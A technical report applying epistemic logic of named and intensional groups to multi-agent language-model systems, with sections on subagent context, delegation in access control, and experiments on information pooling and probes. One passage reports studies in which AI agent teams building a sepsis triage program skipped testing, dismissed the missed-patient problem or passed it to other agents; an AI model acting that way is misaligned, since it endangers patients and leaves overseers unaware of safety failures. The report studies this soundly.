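Grove and Halpern's basic language has no sentences that state who bears a name. If it did, a longer formula would work: "A is in use and A knows φ, or B is in use and B knows φ". *Revisiting Epistemic Logic with Names* (Bílková, Christoff and Roy, 2021) shows that the language also cannot express what a particular agent knows, because it cannot distinguish between agents with the same name.

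The two operators obey weaker principles than knowledge usually does. If no agent is named n, then everyone named n trivially knows everything, even contradictions, while nobody named n knows anything. One agent named n may know p and another may know q although neither knows both, as with the frames of mind in the logic of local reasoning.

Introspection fails too, even if every agent satisfies S5. Kooi (2008), in *Dynamic Term-Modal Logic*, gives the example of a class's worst student, who knows that Scott wrote *Waverley* but does not know that he is the worst student. The model has three worlds and two students, here called Adam and Bob:

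| World | Did Scott write it? | Worst student | Worlds Adam cannot exclude | Worlds Bob cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Adam | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | Yes | Bob | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | No | Either | 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

In world 1, the worst student is Adam, who knows that Scott wrote *Waverley*. But Adam cannot rule out world 2, where the worst student is Bob, who does not know this. So in world 1, the worst student knows that Scott wrote *Waverley* but does not know that the worst student knows it.

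The class as a whole does not know it either. If Adam and Bob pool their information in world 1, they still cannot exclude world 2. In PADEL, by contrast, a whole always knows whether a permanent part knows a given sentence, because each name refers to the same agent in every state. The class knows what Adam knows, but it does not know whether Adam is the worst student.

### Groups built from other groups

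Grove and Halpern's plain names have no connections with each other, so the language cannot even express that one group is a subgroup of another. Bílková and Sedlár (2023), in *Epistemic Logics of Structured Intensional Groups*, add such connections by building complex names, called terms, from simpler ones. A term picks out a set of agents at each world, and the modeller chooses the operations that form terms. The framework covers several kinds of structure:

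| Structure | What the operations do | A principle that holds |
|---|---|---|
| Union | $a + b$ picks out everyone in either group | Someone in $a + b$ believes φ if and only if someone in a or someone in b does |
| Boolean | "And", "or" and "not" combine properties of agents | Everyone in "a or b" believes φ if and only if everyone in a and everyone in b does |
| Composition | $a \cdot b$ represents what a believes about the beliefs of b | Everyone in $a \cdot b$ believes φ if and only if everyone in a believes that everyone in b believes φ |
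| Pooling | $a^{\cap}$ adds an imaginary agent for each non-empty subgroup of a, with that subgroup's combined information | Someone in $a^{\cap}$ knows φ if and only if some members of a have distributed knowledge of φ |

Grove and Halpern had already considered the Boolean case. The framework also covers groups defined in description logic, a family of languages for classifying things by their properties and relations. Bílková and Sedlár give complete axiom systems for unions, composition, and unions with pooling.

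Their example of composition is a referee who reviews an anonymous paper. He knows that Bonnie, Carrie or both of them wrote it. He thinks one of its proofs is wrong, but he knows that the authors, whoever they are, think it is correct. To check whether he knows this, one has to look at the beliefs of different people in different worlds. In a world where Carrie wrote the paper alone, Bonnie's opinion of the proof is irrelevant.

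Whether the framework can express containment depends on the operations. With unions, a is a subgroup of b if $a + b = b$. But this is an equation between groups, not a formula that can be true in one world and false in another, and Bílková and Sedlár do not pursue such equations. Formulas with unions alone cannot express containment, because they cannot distinguish between groups that have different members but the same information.

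Boolean terms are enough. Every agent knows the tautology $\top$, so "someone who is in a but not in b knows $\top$" is true exactly when there is such an agent. Its negation therefore expresses that every member of a is a member of b:

$\neg S_{a \wedge \bar{b}}\top$

If this formula is true in a world, then whatever someone in a knows there, someone in b knows too, which is a form of monotonicity. But nobody in b has to know that a is a subgroup, whereas a whole in PADEL has to know its parts. The formula also expresses less than containment in PADEL, because it compares two sets of agents, and neither set has a local state of its own. A device in PADEL has its own process in addition to those of its sensors.

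### Pooling when membership is uncertain

Distributed knowledge extends to intensional groups by pooling, in each world, the information of whoever belongs to the group there. Bílková and colleagues define it for groups picked out by a name, and Yang (2025), in *Impure Simplicial Complex and Term-Modal Logic with Assignment Operators*, defines it for groups picked out by a formula about an agent x. The definitions differ only for an empty group, which knows nothing under the first and knows whatever is true in every world under the second.

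Yang's language is designed for systems in which agents may be dead, for example because a process has crashed. If a considers it possible that b is dead, the sentence "a knows that b knows p" is ambiguous. The language therefore requires the writer to say either "a knows that if b is alive, b knows p" or "a knows that b is alive and knows p".

A group of this kind may know p without knowing that it knows p. The two sensors from the first section show why. A reads x, B reads y, and all four combinations are possible. The table lists the members of two groups.

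| World | Sensors that read 1 | Sensor that reads 1 while the other reads 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | A and B | None |
| 10 | A | A |
| 01 | B | B |
| 00 | None | None |

In world 10 the group in the last column consists of A, so it knows that x is 1. But A cannot rule out world 11, where the group is empty and does not know that x is 1. The group therefore does not know that it knows that x is 1. A knows that x is 1 but does not know that it is a member of the group, because its membership depends on B's reading.

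The sensors that read 1 do not have this problem, because each knows that it is a member. Yang proves that this condition is enough for positive introspection. Suppose that group G knows p in world w, and let v be any world that the members of G cannot jointly exclude.

1. Every member of G knows in w that it belongs to the group, so it also belongs to the group in v.
2. The members' relations are equivalence relations, so together they cannot exclude the same worlds in v as in w. They therefore know p in v too.
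3. The group may have additional members in v, but these can only add knowledge, so the whole group knows p in v.

Since v was arbitrary, the group knows in w that it knows p. Yang shows that the condition holds whenever membership depends only on an agent's own basic properties and on what it knows or does not know.

Additional members can still make negative introspection fail. In world 10, only A reads 1, and the group of sensors that read 1 does not know that y is 1, since y is 0. But A cannot exclude world 11, where B is also in the group and the group knows that y is 1. So the group does not know that it lacks this knowledge. Yang found only uninteresting groups that avoid the problem, such as the group of all existing agents, which knows every truth in these models.

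Both principles hold again if the group has a permanent member that always knows exactly who belongs. The group then has the same members in every world it cannot exclude, so its pooled relation is an equivalence relation. In PADEL, the whole's own process plays this role because it lists the direct parts. In a company, a personnel office with an accurate list of employees could do the same.

Uncertainty about membership can also make common knowledge easier to reach. In world 11, it is common knowledge among the sensors that read 1 that at least one bit is 1. This is not common knowledge between A and B as a fixed pair, because A cannot rule out world 10, where B cannot rule out world 00. But B does not read 1 in world 10, so B is outside the group there and its uncertainty does not affect the group's common knowledge. Bílková and colleagues make the same point with a model that has the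 same relations.

### Learning who belongs

An event can reveal membership without anyone announcing it. Kooi describes a professor who keeps changing his mind about which colleagues are his friends. Every year he messages only his friends to say whether his birthday party will be in the pub or at his house. All his colleagues know this custom.

Kooi's event model has one event for each of the two messages. Its relations belong to groups instead of individuals, so friends can tell the messages apart and everyone else cannot. An extra condition lets agents distinguish two worlds if they would receive different information in them. A colleague therefore learns whether he is a friend from whether he gets a message, although the messages are only about the party. Afterwards, the friends have common knowledge of where the party will be, but not of who the friends are.

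### Adding and removing agents

Neither Kooi's updates nor those of PADEL change the set of agents. In PADEL, entering and exiting only move agents that already exist. *Changing agents and ascribing beliefs in dynamic epistemic logic* (Singh, Lodaya and Khemani, 2022) extends event models with updates that add or delete agents. Its logic describes belief, which can be false. An agent exists in a world if it considers at least one world possible there.

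The agents in a group can then be wrong about who belongs to it. In one example, John moves out of a dormitory, and only the warden, a guard and the people in his hall notice. The other residents still believe that he lives there. An agent can also exist only in someone's beliefs. In the children's story *The Gruffalo*, a mouse invents a monster to frighten a fox. After the update, the fox believes that the gruffalo exists and wants to eat foxes, while the mouse believes that it does not exist.

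The update can specify a new agent's beliefs, as the mouse does for the gruffalo, or the new agent can inherit them from the observers, who are the agents that see exactly what happens. An agent that inherits its beliefs considers a world possible if any observer does. So if a new warden joins the dormitory and the guard believes p but the residents do not, the warden does not come to believe p.

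Here the newcomer gets only what the observers agree on, and the observers learn nothing of what it believed before. The reverse happens when A enters C in PADEL, because the whole gains access to A's information and can combine it with its own.

Singh and colleagues' axiom for inherited beliefs implies that a newcomer believes a basic fact if it is true and all the observers believed it beforehand. But their definition of the update also takes the transitive closure of the newcomer's relation, adding the links needed to make the relation transitive. This preserves positive introspection but contradicts the axiom.

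For example, suppose both bits are 1 and sensors A and B observe the arrival of a new agent N. Both sensors know that at least one bit is 1, so by the axiom N believes it too. By the definition, however, N considers 10 possible at 11 because A does, and considers 00 possible at 10 because B does. The closure then links 11 to 00, so N does not believe that at least one bit is 1. The axiom is therefore not sound for this definition, contrary to the paper's theorem.

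Under the definition, a newcomer without earlier beliefs inherits only what is common belief among the observers. Singh and colleagues explain inheritance as joining a group by reading its public web page. The assumption is reasonable in that case, because a fact that every member believes privately would not be on the page.

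## Ascribing knowledge to an AI system that delegates to subagents

Some AI systems start new subagents in the middle of a task and discard them once they report back. In a typical design, one run of a language model, the coordinator, divides the task and starts further runs, of the same model or another, to do the parts. Developers document what information each run receives, returns and leaves behind, but do not analyse it with epistemic logic. Yermakova and Baltag mention "virtual" systems only as a possible application of PADEL. The two-file example below, including its knowledge ascriptions and comparisons with PADEL, is therefore this report's own application of the logic to the documented designs.

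### What a subagent receives and returns

A language model produces its output from its context, which contains instructions, earlier messages and the results of any tools it has used. A context can hold only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that starts three to five subagents in parallel. Each subagent has its own context, searches independently and condenses its findings for the lead agent.

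In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a subagent starts with its own instructions, a task message from the coordinator and, in most cases, the project's standing instructions, according to Anthropic's documentation. It ordinarily does not receive the coordinator's conversation or the files the coordinator has read, but a subagent called a fork inherits the whole conversation. Either way, the subagent's tool calls stay in its own context, and only its final result returns to the coordinator.

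OpenAI's *Multi-agent* (2026) describes a similar design, in which the coordinator decides how much of its context to pass to subagents. Subagents can start their own subagents, and each subagent returns its final answer to the agent that started it.

| System | What a subagent starts with | What returns | What a developer can inspect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A task message and instructions, or the whole conversation for a fork | A final report | A separate transcript for each subagent, which the tool deletes after 30 days by default |
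| OpenAI's Responses API | A task and as much context as the coordinator passes on | A final answer, and sometimes earlier messages | A record of who started or messaged whom, with the messages themselves encrypted |
| OpenAI's Agents API | Its own context, and access to any shared files | Results for the coordinator to combine | Saved records that include each subagent's history |

Logs of the same system can also differ. In the Agents API, the live stream of events can omit messages between agents, so OpenAI directs developers to the saved records for the full history. Anthropic monitors patterns of decisions and interactions in its research system, but not the contents of individual conversations. A log limited to such patterns could show that a subagent opened a file, but not what it found there.

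### A fault that spans two files

Suppose a coordinator C sends subagent A to review a file that calculates prices and subagent B to review a file that prints invoices. Let x be 1 if the price file produces dollars and 0 if it produces cents, and let y be 1 if the invoice file expects dollars and 0 if it expects cents. If x and y differ, every invoice is wrong by a factor of 100, although neither file contains a mistake by itself.

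The possible worlds are again 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the fault is present in 01 and 10. The actual world is 10. C opens neither file. Each subagent returns the summary "No errors found in this file", which it would also return in the other three worlds.

Once A and B have read their files, their contexts distinguish the same worlds as the two sensors did. A knows that x is 1 and B knows that y is 0, but neither knows of the fault. Each of the two summaries that C receives is the same in all four worlds, so C cannot exclude any world.

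In OpenAI's example for the Agents API, two subagents each review the notes for a different software release. The coordinator's input already includes both sets of notes, so its context contains everything its subagents read. By contrast, Claude Code's documentation recommends subagents partly to keep long files and logs out of the coordinator's context.

For better summaries to let C know in every world whether the fault is present, both must reveal the unit. Suppose A's summary is the same for dollars and cents. Then, whatever y is, C cannot tell the world where x = 0 from the world where x = 1, and exactly one of them has the fault. The same argument applies to B's summary.

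C therefore has to ask for the units before it has any reason to think they matter. OpenAI's *Subagents* describes an experimental feature of Codex, the company's programming tool, that lets a user assign one subagent to each row of a table and require all of them to answer in a fixed format. A required field for the currency unit would reveal the fault, but only a user who had thought of units would include it.

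If the subagents can message each other, A can tell B that the price file produces dollars, and B can report to C that "the units do not match". C then knows that there is a fault, but it cannot tell 01 from 10, so it does not know which file uses which unit.

Both solutions require reliable reports. If A might read "cents" but report "dollars", then when A reports "dollars", C learns only that A made that report.

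### Three choices of knower

"The system" in this example could refer to any of the following:

- **The coordinator's context.** Its relation is $\sim_C$.
- **The live contexts.** These are the contexts of C and of every subagent that the system still keeps open. While A and B are open, the relation is $\sim_C \cap \sim_A \cap \sim_B$.
- **The full record.** This adds the logs, which here contain complete transcripts of what each subagent read.

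The table gives the number of worlds that each knower cannot rule out, given what the contexts and logs contain at that moment.

| Stage | Coordinator's context | Live contexts | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither subagent has opened its file | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Both have read their files | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Both have returned their summaries | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| The system closes A | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| The system closes B | 4 | 4 | 1 |
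| The system deletes the logs | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If a knower here considers two or four worlds possible, it does not know of the fault. For example, after the system closes A, worlds 00 and 10 are both compatible with the live contexts, and only 10 has the fault.

Monotonicity holds by definition for the live contexts and the full record, because both relations are intersections that include every open subagent's relation. It fails for the coordinator's context, because A knows that x is 1 and C does not. This failure is the access objection applied to a system whose connections a developer can look up.

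When a fork starts, its context contains the coordinator's whole conversation, so it knows whatever the coordinator knows from that conversation. It may then come to know more than the coordinator, which receives only the fork's final result.

The names of agents can make the coordinator look like a whole that contains its subagents. OpenAI's Responses API uses paths such as `/root/reviewer/tester`, but these show which agent started which. If they meant containment in PADEL, the coordinator `/root` would know everything the tester knows. To represent the coordinator's actual information, PADEL needs a separate agent S for the system, with C beside its subagents:

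```
S  system
├── C  coordinator
├── A  reads the price file
└── B  reads the invoice file
```

None of the three knowers includes the files themselves, although the coordinator and subagents share a filesystem in the Agents API. If the shared files belonged to the system's local state, the system would know of the fault before any agent opened them. Someone who asks whether the system noticed the fault would hardly accept a yes at that point. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, make no difference in this example because they are the same in all four worlds.

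### Tool calls that the coordinator cannot see

When A opens the price file, the executors of the action are A and the tool that returns the text. S contains A, so in PADEL S also takes part in this call and can distinguish it from every other call. The same is true of every tool call by any subagent at any depth.

C takes no part in A's calls, so it cannot tell whether A read the whole file or stopped after the first page if A's report is the same either way. C also cannot tell whether A changed the file or only read it, unless C later checks the file.

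Because agents in PADEL can count each other's actions, C could still distinguish a review with three tool calls from one with forty. In practice, a coordinator that receives only a final report has this count only if the report includes it.

A developer can often find out things that C cannot. For example, a developer with the record of a command in the Agents API can look up which agent ran it. The user may also know more than the coordinator. When a background subagent in Claude Code needs permission for a tool call, the user sees a request that names the subagent.

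### Shortened contexts and closed subagents

As a context fills up, a system may replace older material with a summary, a process developers call compaction. OpenAI's Responses API compacts the coordinator's context and each subagent's context separately. Anthropic's research system truncates a context that exceeds 200,000 tokens, so the lead agent first saves its plan to external memory.

Suppose compaction replaces the text of the price file in A's context with the note "price file reviewed, no errors". The note would be the same if the file used cents, so A's context no longer shows that x is 1, or that A knew this one step earlier. This violates perfect recall. The live contexts lose the same information and no longer rule out 00. Monotonicity still holds for them, because it compares what a whole and its parts know at a single moment.

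Knowledge based on the current context can shrink and grow again, because an agent can recover what its context has lost. The lead agent in the research system can reread its saved plan. In Claude Code, a developer can give a subagent a memory directory that persists across conversations. Claude Code then adds the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the directory's main file, whichever is less, to the subagent's instructions in each conversation.

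Closing a subagent removes one relation from the intersection, so worlds that only this subagent could rule out become possible again. But in PADEL, a whole never loses what it learned through a part that has left. The updates of Singh and colleagues can delete agents, so they are closer to these systems in this respect. PADEL's fixed set of agents also fits the Responses API poorly, because the API sets no fixed limit on how many subagents a run can create.

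It is not always clear when a subagent has ceased to exist. Claude Code can resume most finished subagents with their full history, but its built-in Explore and Plan subagents run once and cannot be resumed. A finished subagent that can be resumed exists mainly as a stored transcript, which is both a log and a context for possible later use. Whether it counts as a live context depends on whether "live" includes contexts the system could reopen or only those in use.

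Reused names also make it harder to ascribe knowledge to subagents. Each time Claude Code starts a subagent, it creates a new instance, which can take over an old one's name. The tool does not deliver a message if the name now refers to a different agent from the one the sender reached before. Because "the reviewer" can refer to different instances at different times, a statement such as "the reviewer knew" may be true of one instance and false of the next.

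### When one party speaks for another

Delegation also has a meaning in computer security. *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) describes it as one principal's ability to give another the authority to act on its behalf. A principal is any source of statements or requests, such as a user, a machine or a communication channel.

Their logic has formulas of the form "A says s", where s can be a claim or a request. Each principal A has a relation R(A) between worlds, and "A says s" is true in a world if s is true in every world that R(A) links it to. A speaks for B, written $A \Rightarrow B$, if $R(B) \subseteq R(A)$. It follows that

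$(A \Rightarrow B) \rightarrow ((A \text{ says } s) \rightarrow (B \text{ says } s))$

The condition has the same form as monotonicity in PADEL, where the whole's relation is contained in the part's relation. But "says" differs from "knows" because R(A) does not have to be reflexive, so what A says may be false. A separate formula, "A controls s", expresses trust and means that if A says s, then s is true. If a server trusts B on s, and A speaks for B, the server must also trust A on s.

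Suppose a program P speaks for a user U, and P sends a server a request to delete a report while U is asleep. In this logic, U says that the server should delete the report, and a server that trusts U on this will delete it. But U's local state is the same whether or not P makes the request, so U does not know about the request. The speaks-for relation determines whose requests count as U's, but it does not give U any information about them.

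The two logics also combine agents in opposite ways. Abadi and colleagues use $A \wedge B$ for two principals who act as cosigners. The pair says s only if both members say s, so its relation is the union of theirs:

$R(A \wedge B) = R(A) \cup R(B)$

Pooled knowledge uses the intersection. In the two-file example, suppose A says only that the price file produces dollars and B says only that the invoice file expects cents. As cosigners they say neither, but their pooled knowledge includes both facts, which together imply the fault. The union is right for a payment that needs two signatures, since neither person can authorize it alone.

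Whether a service grants a request may also depend on who is acting for whom. The calculus distinguishes "B quoting A", in which B merely says that A says something, from "B for A", which also requires that A has delegated to B. A file server can then grant a user's direct request but refuse the same request from an untrusted workstation, even if the user has delegated to that workstation. Delegation can also be chained, as in "C for (B for A)".

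### Delegation to AI agents

Recent proposals apply this tradition to AI agents. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) defines full delegation as unconditional "speaks for", where the agent acts for a user without constraints. It adds more limited forms, in which a delegation covers only some resources, holds only under certain conditions, expires, needs several people's approval, or allows only a fixed number of onward delegations.

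In one example, Bob delegates to an agent for an hour. The agent may open a folder if Bob may open it, the delegation is still valid, and the agent has an active session in the part of the organization that the folder belongs to. The agent loses access when the hour is over.

But an agent that has already read a document in the folder may still have the text in its context. Ending the delegation removes the agent's authority to open the document but doesn't remove its knowledge of the contents. To remove that knowledge, the system would have to delete the text from every context and log that contains it.

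Ibrahim and Li also require a reliable record of events relevant to authorization. In the two-file example, such a record could show why A was allowed to open the price file and on whose behalf. By itself, it would not show which unit A found there, so it would not establish what anyone knew.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that outside services should be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, which user it acts for, and what that user has permitted. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) separates who acts for whom from the limits on delegated authority. One system it covers, VERA, lets an agent keep its access after one delegation ends if another independent chain of authorization is still valid. An agent in VERA can thus have authority from two sources, whereas an agent in PADEL can have only one direct container.

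Information can also pass without authority. Wei (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, lists context that informs an agent's decisions "without carrying authority" among the features of AI agents that older access control handles poorly. In Claude Code, for example, a subagent's report arrives under a header stating that any instructions or approvals in it "carry no authority from you", meaning the user. If A reports that the price file produces dollars and that the user has approved a change, the coordinator may learn the currency from the report but must not treat the reported approval as permission.

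### What a claim that "the system knew" must specify

Suppose the invoices go out with the wrong amounts, and a customer complains that the system knew about the fault. To have a definite truth value, the claim has to specify:

- which contexts, logs and files belong to the knower;
- the time, including whether compaction or deletion had already removed something;
- the fact in question, since A's knowledge of one unit is not knowledge of the fault;
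- the possible situations, including whether a subagent's report could have been wrong;
- whether "knew" means that the information determined the fact, or that some process could have worked it out and used it.

One precise version is "When the coordinator approved the release, the contexts of A and B together ruled out every situation without the fault, but the coordinator's context did not." This is true in the example if both subagents were still open and each context still contained its file's unit. It can be true even if no process compared the units.

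If the customer complains that the system should have stopped the release, the relevant knower is whatever controlled the approval. Here that was the coordinator, which did not know of the fault. The customer could still blame the developer for not designing the system to request the units. A week later, with the subagents closed but their transcripts intact, an investigator could correctly say that the full record shows the fault, although no running agent knew of it.

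## Measured gaps between what the parts hold and what the whole uses

In the two-file example, the subagents' contexts together reveal a fault that the coordinator never learns about. Experiments with language models measure such gaps by comparing the information in a system's parts with the system's outputs or actions. These experiments count correct answers, which can come from lucky guesses as well as knowledge, and none tests a logic directly.

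### Facts that nobody mentions

The psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced hidden-profile tasks in 1985 to study how groups pool information. Each member receives some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has. The shared facts favour a wrong option, and only the full set supports the right one. The design suits teams of language models because, as *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) notes, each agent works on its own context without automatic access to the global state.

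*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate a village. The first knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and the second that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth that a fire is blocking the truck. The first two facts rule out the bridge and the last two rule out the tunnel, which leaves North Hill. The agents therefore have distributed knowledge of the right destination, at least by ordinary standards of judgement.

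Li and colleagues ran ten sessions per task with each of 15 models. After discussion, the agents chose the right option 30.1% of the time, about as often as random guessing among three options would. Single agents with all the facts chose it 80.7% of the time. People also had this difficulty on three of the tasks, where members of four-person groups were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start.

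To find the cause, Li and colleagues varied the discussion on 18 tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Arrangement | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| An extra agent summarizes what the others have said | 24.1 | 71.3 |
| Agents exchange one or two facts each and question the leading option before they vote | 80.0 | 72.7 |
| Each agent's first message contains everything it received | 92.6 | 98.2 |

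The agents can combine the facts once they have them, but in free discussion they often leave out the ones that matter. Every fact here is already an English sentence, unlike in the failures of full communication described earlier, where members had no sentences for what they knew. The last arrangement comes close to resolution, the operation that gives every member the whole group's information.

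The size of the gap depends partly on the design. The agents do not know that their information differs, and they are told to reply in one or two sentences. GPT-4.1 also generated 57 of the tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only those that it usually solved when given all the facts and usually failed when given one agent's share. The results show that agents can fail to pool their information, but not how often this happens in ordinary work.

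### Facts buried in documents

In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used more realistic material, including contracts, company filings, medical papers and software. For each of 341 problems, they identified a minimal set of facts that together support the right decision. They then tested eight models under three conditions. The success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower when each team member received one fact than when a single model had all of them. It fell by a further 19.9 points when the members had to find the facts in source documents.

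The first drop concerns the difference between distributed knowledge and what reaches the deciding agent. The second is closer to the difference between external and algorithmic knowledge, because an agent with a document in its context has the document's facts but may not extract them. Neither drop can be attributed to a single cause, since each pair of conditions also differs in other ways, such as how the material is presented.

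A coordinator's questions can limit what it learns. In 59 finance problems, teams did better when members spoke in turn than when a coordinator chose whom to question. The advantage was 17.8 points when each member had one fact and 31.4 points when one member had all but one of the facts. The coordinator often asked that member a narrow question, so it received only some of those facts. The coordinator in the two-file example has the same problem with currency units.

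Additional messages can also make decisions worse. In 44 tax problems, some team members had source documents but none of the required facts. With their messages included in the discussion, the final decision was right 21.2% of the time. Park and colleagues then deleted those messages, left all the others unchanged and asked for a new decision, which was right 68.9% of the time. Extra information never reduces external knowledge, so the loss must come from how the deciding model used the information it had. The experiment does not show whether the deleted messages were too long, distracting or contradictory.

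Newer models do not reliably narrow the gap. In HiddenBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, scoring 67.1% as a team and 98.1% as a single agent with all the facts. But versions of GPT-5 were hardly better in teams than the smaller, older GPT-4.1 Mini, although they reasoned better alone. Stronger models have come out since. The smaller average gap in TeamGym is not evidence of progress, because its tasks differ and do not use shared facts chosen to mislead.

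Training on team tasks may help more. Park and colleagues rewarded a small model only for the quality of its team's final decision. On new problems with larger teams, its average score rose from 25.5% to 40.8%. The share of required facts that appeared in the discussion did not clearly increase, so a better decision does not by itself show that a team pooled more information.

### Problems that nobody takes on

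A team can also fail when its members have access to the same files. Shen, Zhu and colleagues found that teams can behave less ethically than a single agent running on the same model (*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, 2026), and Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues investigated why (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026).

In one task, agents write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program should catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average, but no program can do both. Either one agent writes the whole program, or a team does, with a manager dividing the work among eight programmers. In a second task, agents write a program that recommends news articles, and they have to choose between attracting views and avoiding misinformation.

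Srinivasan and colleagues tested five Claude models, typically with about 30 runs per arrangement. In the first task, the safety score is the percentage of sepsis cases caught. In the second, it is the percentage of recommended articles that are not misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams scored than a single agent.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
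| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, has the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer therefore cannot predict a team's behavior from how well its model performs on its own.

A language model then labelled the transcripts. On the sepsis task, teams running on Mythos Preview were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix the problem after noticing it. Some agents ignored the problem, argued that it needed no fix, or said that another agent should deal with it. Across all five models, differences in testing, noticing and fixing account statistically for 84% of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the news task, which is not statistically significant.

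These failures raise two questions about what a team knows. If nobody tests the program, the fact that it misses patients may not appear in any agent's context. As in the two-file example, whether the team still knows this depends on whether its local state includes the shared files. If one programmer notices the problem and does nothing, the team knows about it by monotonicity and believes it in the logic of local reasoning, but neither principle determines who should act.

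The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to have one programmer test the finished program, with the authority to change any part of it. This brought teams close to the single agent's score in most cases, though with Opus 4.6 they remained 8 points behind on the news task. A group chat, mutual review and telling every programmer that they were responsible for safety did not reliably help. In ten consulting tasks, a similar combination worked best for Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap on those tasks.

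All the models were Claude models, so other companies' models may behave differently. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the arrangements at random, so the remedies caused the improvements. But they only observed whether agents tested, noticed and fixed problems, so the 84% is not proof that these behaviours caused the gap.

### A verdict inside one network

Researchers can also treat a single network as a composite, with its layers as the parts and its answer as what the whole does. To look for information in the layers, they train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input).

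Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked the small model Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. The model answered "yes" every time, which was correct for exactly half of them. An internal probe trained on arguments with other logical structures was right 89.8% of the time.

Most of this information had reached the model's output. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and in this test it produced the highest-scoring token. "Yes" always scored higher than "no", but usually by a wider margin when the conclusion was valid. Counting an answer as "yes" only when the margin was wide enough raised accuracy to 81.0%. In two larger models, the probe was barely better than these scores at separating valid from invalid conclusions. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*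 (2026) reports a similar result for six models that had to track a variable's value through a program. When a model answered wrongly, a probe could often recover the right value, but it never did better than the model's own output scores.

In the external sense, the network knows whether the conclusion follows as soon as it receives the argument, because the premises settle the matter. A probe tests the narrower claim that a simple calculation on the activations gives the answer. This resembles algorithmic knowledge, but algorithmic knowledge requires the algorithm to be part of the agent's local state, and the probe is not part of the network. Researchers fit the probe using the correct answers, so it contains information that the network may lack, such as where to put the threshold. The network and the probe can work out the answer together, but this does not show that the network can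 do so alone.

A probe may also detect something other than the fact in question. Villuri and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one. The AUC was 0.96 with the premises and 0.82 without them, so much of the signal came from how plausible the conclusion sounded on its own.

### Recoverable information that a network does not use

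Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to make models act on such information. Of their 400 patient descriptions, 144 included an urgent hazard. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged only 65 of these (45%), although a probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98. The most successful method shifted the model's activations toward those typical of hazards it had caught. This corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 4 that it had caught. Three other methods produced no net improvement.

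This does not prove that the model cannot use the information, since another method might work. The gap is also smaller than the two percentages make it look. The share of hazards flagged depends on a threshold, unlike an AUC. Also, 132 of the 144 hazards came from cases written by a physician, and 188 of the 256 harmless cases came from real patient messages, so a probe that recognized only the source of a text would have an AUC of about 0.83.

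Recognizing an answer can also be easier than producing it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 factual questions to three models and sampled 1,000 answers per question. Probes ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than any tested method based on the models' output probabilities, with an average relative gap of 40%. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer, but the probe ranked it first once the researchers added it to the list. The register that holds the product of two large primes is similar, because checking a proposed factor takes one division but finding one may be infeasible.

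*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) provides the closest parallel to a whole that fails to combine what its parts hold. In some of its tasks, a model has to retrieve two numbers and add them. When the model gets the sum wrong, both numbers can usually still be recovered from its activations, but the sum is almost entirely absent. The network does not appear to have added the numbers, even though they determine the sum, just as the readings of two sensors determine whether they match.

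A fact may be present in a model even when researchers cannot decode it. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study of 72 combinations of task and model. In 5 of them, an internal vector steered the output even though a probe and two other methods could not recover the answer.
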